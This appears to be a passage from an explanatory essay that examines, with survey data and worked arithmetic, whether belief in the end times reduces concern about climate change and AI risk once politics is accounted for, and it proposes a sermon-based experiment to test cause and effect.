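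(39 × 51 − 14 × 40) ÷ 25 ≈ 57 per cent

That is only five points below the share among people who don't think the end times have come. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who expect things to get worse. Even among them, two-thirds said climate change was at least somewhat serious.

### Could it just be politics?

Republicans worry much less about climate change than Democrats do, and they are also more likely to think we are living in the end times. People who hold that belief could therefore worry less about climate change, on average, than people who don't, even if the belief itself had no effect.

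In Pew's survey, 83 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, considered climate change extremely or very serious, a difference of 58 points. Even if belief in the end times made no difference within either party, the 11-point gap between believers and everyone else would still appear if Republicans' share of believers were 19 percentage points higher than their share of everyone else (11 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.19). A smaller imbalance would explain part of the gap.

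Comparing religious groups suggests that politics matters a great deal.

| Group | Think we are living in the end times | Call climate change extremely or very serious |
|---|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 76% | 68% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% | 34% |
| No religion | 23% | 70% |

Members of historically Black churches are the most likely to believe in the end times, but they are almost as worried about the climate as people with no religion. They also mostly vote for Democrats. Among evangelicals, who belong to similar churches and read the same Bible, 78 per cent of Democrats called climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 17 per cent of Republicans.

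Alper also ran a statistical analysis that held age, education, income and other factors constant. In that analysis, Republicans were 54 points less likely to call climate change extremely or very serious, highly religious people were 10 points less likely, and evangelicals were 5 points less likely. End-times belief was not among the factors listed, so the 11-point gap is a raw comparison and could shrink a good deal after accounting for party.

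Politics can't explain everything, though. Barker and Bearce allowed for ideology and still found that end-times belief had an effect. Billet's team allowed for conservatism, and the beliefs in their questionnaire still predicted how people responded to risks. StudyFinds says these beliefs were stronger predictors than politics, but one of its comparisons is misleading. The beliefs explain 15 per cent of the differences in perceived risk, and StudyFinds compares this with a figure of less than 6 per cent for conservatism. That second figure measures how well conservatism predicts the beliefs themselves, not perceived risk.

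Politics and theology are also hard to separate when people give religious reasons for political views. In Pew's survey, 38 per cent of evangelicals thought climate change was not too serious a problem or not a problem. About three-quarters of them (29 per cent of all evangelicals) gave as a reason that God is in control of the climate, and even more (34 per cent of all evangelicals) said there are much bigger problems in the world. People could choose several reasons. Some may have opposed climate laws first and found a reason in providence afterwards, as John Shimkus may have done in Congress.

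### Do believers dismiss the danger?

Torres's claim is too broad. Billet's team found that people who expect the end soon take global risks more seriously than other people do. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that these believers "care deeply" about the future.

The evidence fits the claim better for people who think that God will bring about the end, but the reported result is that they were less willing to support extreme action, not that they thought the danger was smaller. Paul took the storm seriously although he knew how the voyage would end. A believer might likewise agree that nuclear war would be terrible and still doubt that a government should impose martial law to prevent it. Julie is closer to what Torres has in mind, but she belongs to a congregation that believed the last days had already begun.

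The direction of influence is also hard to determine. Someone who reads about nuclear weapons every day might become frightened and then conclude that the end is near, so the fear would have caused the belief. Someone who dislikes government programmes might find it comforting to think that God has everything in hand. Billet's survey questioned one group of people at a single time, so it can't distinguish these possibilities from the one Torres proposes.

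People who aren't religious give up too. Avery Goods, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,053 Americans in 2024 about whether their country's future is bleak and beyond anyone's control. Goods calls this belief an apocalyptic mindset, and reports for the Center for Political Studies that it was more common among non-Christians and people without a religion than among Christians, and equally common in both parties. People with the strongest apocalyptic mindset were about 10 per cent less motivated to vote, and less likely to go to rallies or give money to campaigns.

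That seems to conflict with Billet's finding that people who think the end is near support more action. But a person can think disaster is close and still think someone could stop it, whereas Goods asked about problems that people might consider impossible to overcome. Goods also asked what people would do themselves, which would take more effort than telling a researcher that the government should spend $3 trillion.

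### What about AI?

There doesn't seem to be a published study on whether end-times belief affects support for AI policy. The nearest evidence concerns religion in general and doesn't suggest that religious people are complacent. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes research by Kozak and Fel, who found that Polish university students with strong religious beliefs seemed more prone to fear AI than other students. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning AI systems that have experiences. Among AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems. Neither study is about extinction, and people might want to ban AI systems that have experiences because they think only God should create beings that do.

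Support for AI safety is now so common that many end-times believers must share it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Suppose that 39 per cent still believe we are living in the end times, as in 2022. Even if every one of the 14 per cent who did not support the standards were an end-times believer, the share of believers who did support them would be:

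(39 − 14) ÷ 39 ≈ 64 per cent

The true figure is probably higher, since some of the other 14 per cent must be people who don't believe in the end times. The belief can't be stopping most believers from supporting this kind of prevention. Support for more demanding measures, such as a long pause in development, could differ.

Politics is likely to complicate future studies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals, while for conservatives it was 44 per cent. If 60 per cent of end-times believers were conservatives and 40 per cent liberals, and the proportions were reversed among everyone else, about 51 per cent of believers would be concerned in 2026, compared with 54 per cent of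 everyone else, even if the belief itself had no effect.

| Year | End-times believers worried about AI | Everyone else worried about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| 2026 | 50.8% | 54.2% |

Before accounting for politics, believers were about as worried as other people in 2023 but less worried three years later. A researcher who ignored politics might have attributed the later gap to end-times belief.

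A better study would also ask people whether they believe God has promised that humanity will survive until the end, which none of these surveys did. Billet's question about divine causes comes closest, but someone can believe that God will end the world one day and still think AI might kill everyone first.

Researchers could test cause and effect with an experiment. They could randomly assign churchgoers to read one of two short sermons on the storm in Acts 27. One would end with the angel's promise that nobody on the ship will die, and the other would go on to Paul's warning that the sailors must stay on board. If the people who read only the promise were less willing to support safety tests for AI, that would lend some support to Kaufman's claim about how belief in providence affects people. If Paul's warning removed the difference, preachers could include it to counter the effect without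 giving up the promise.
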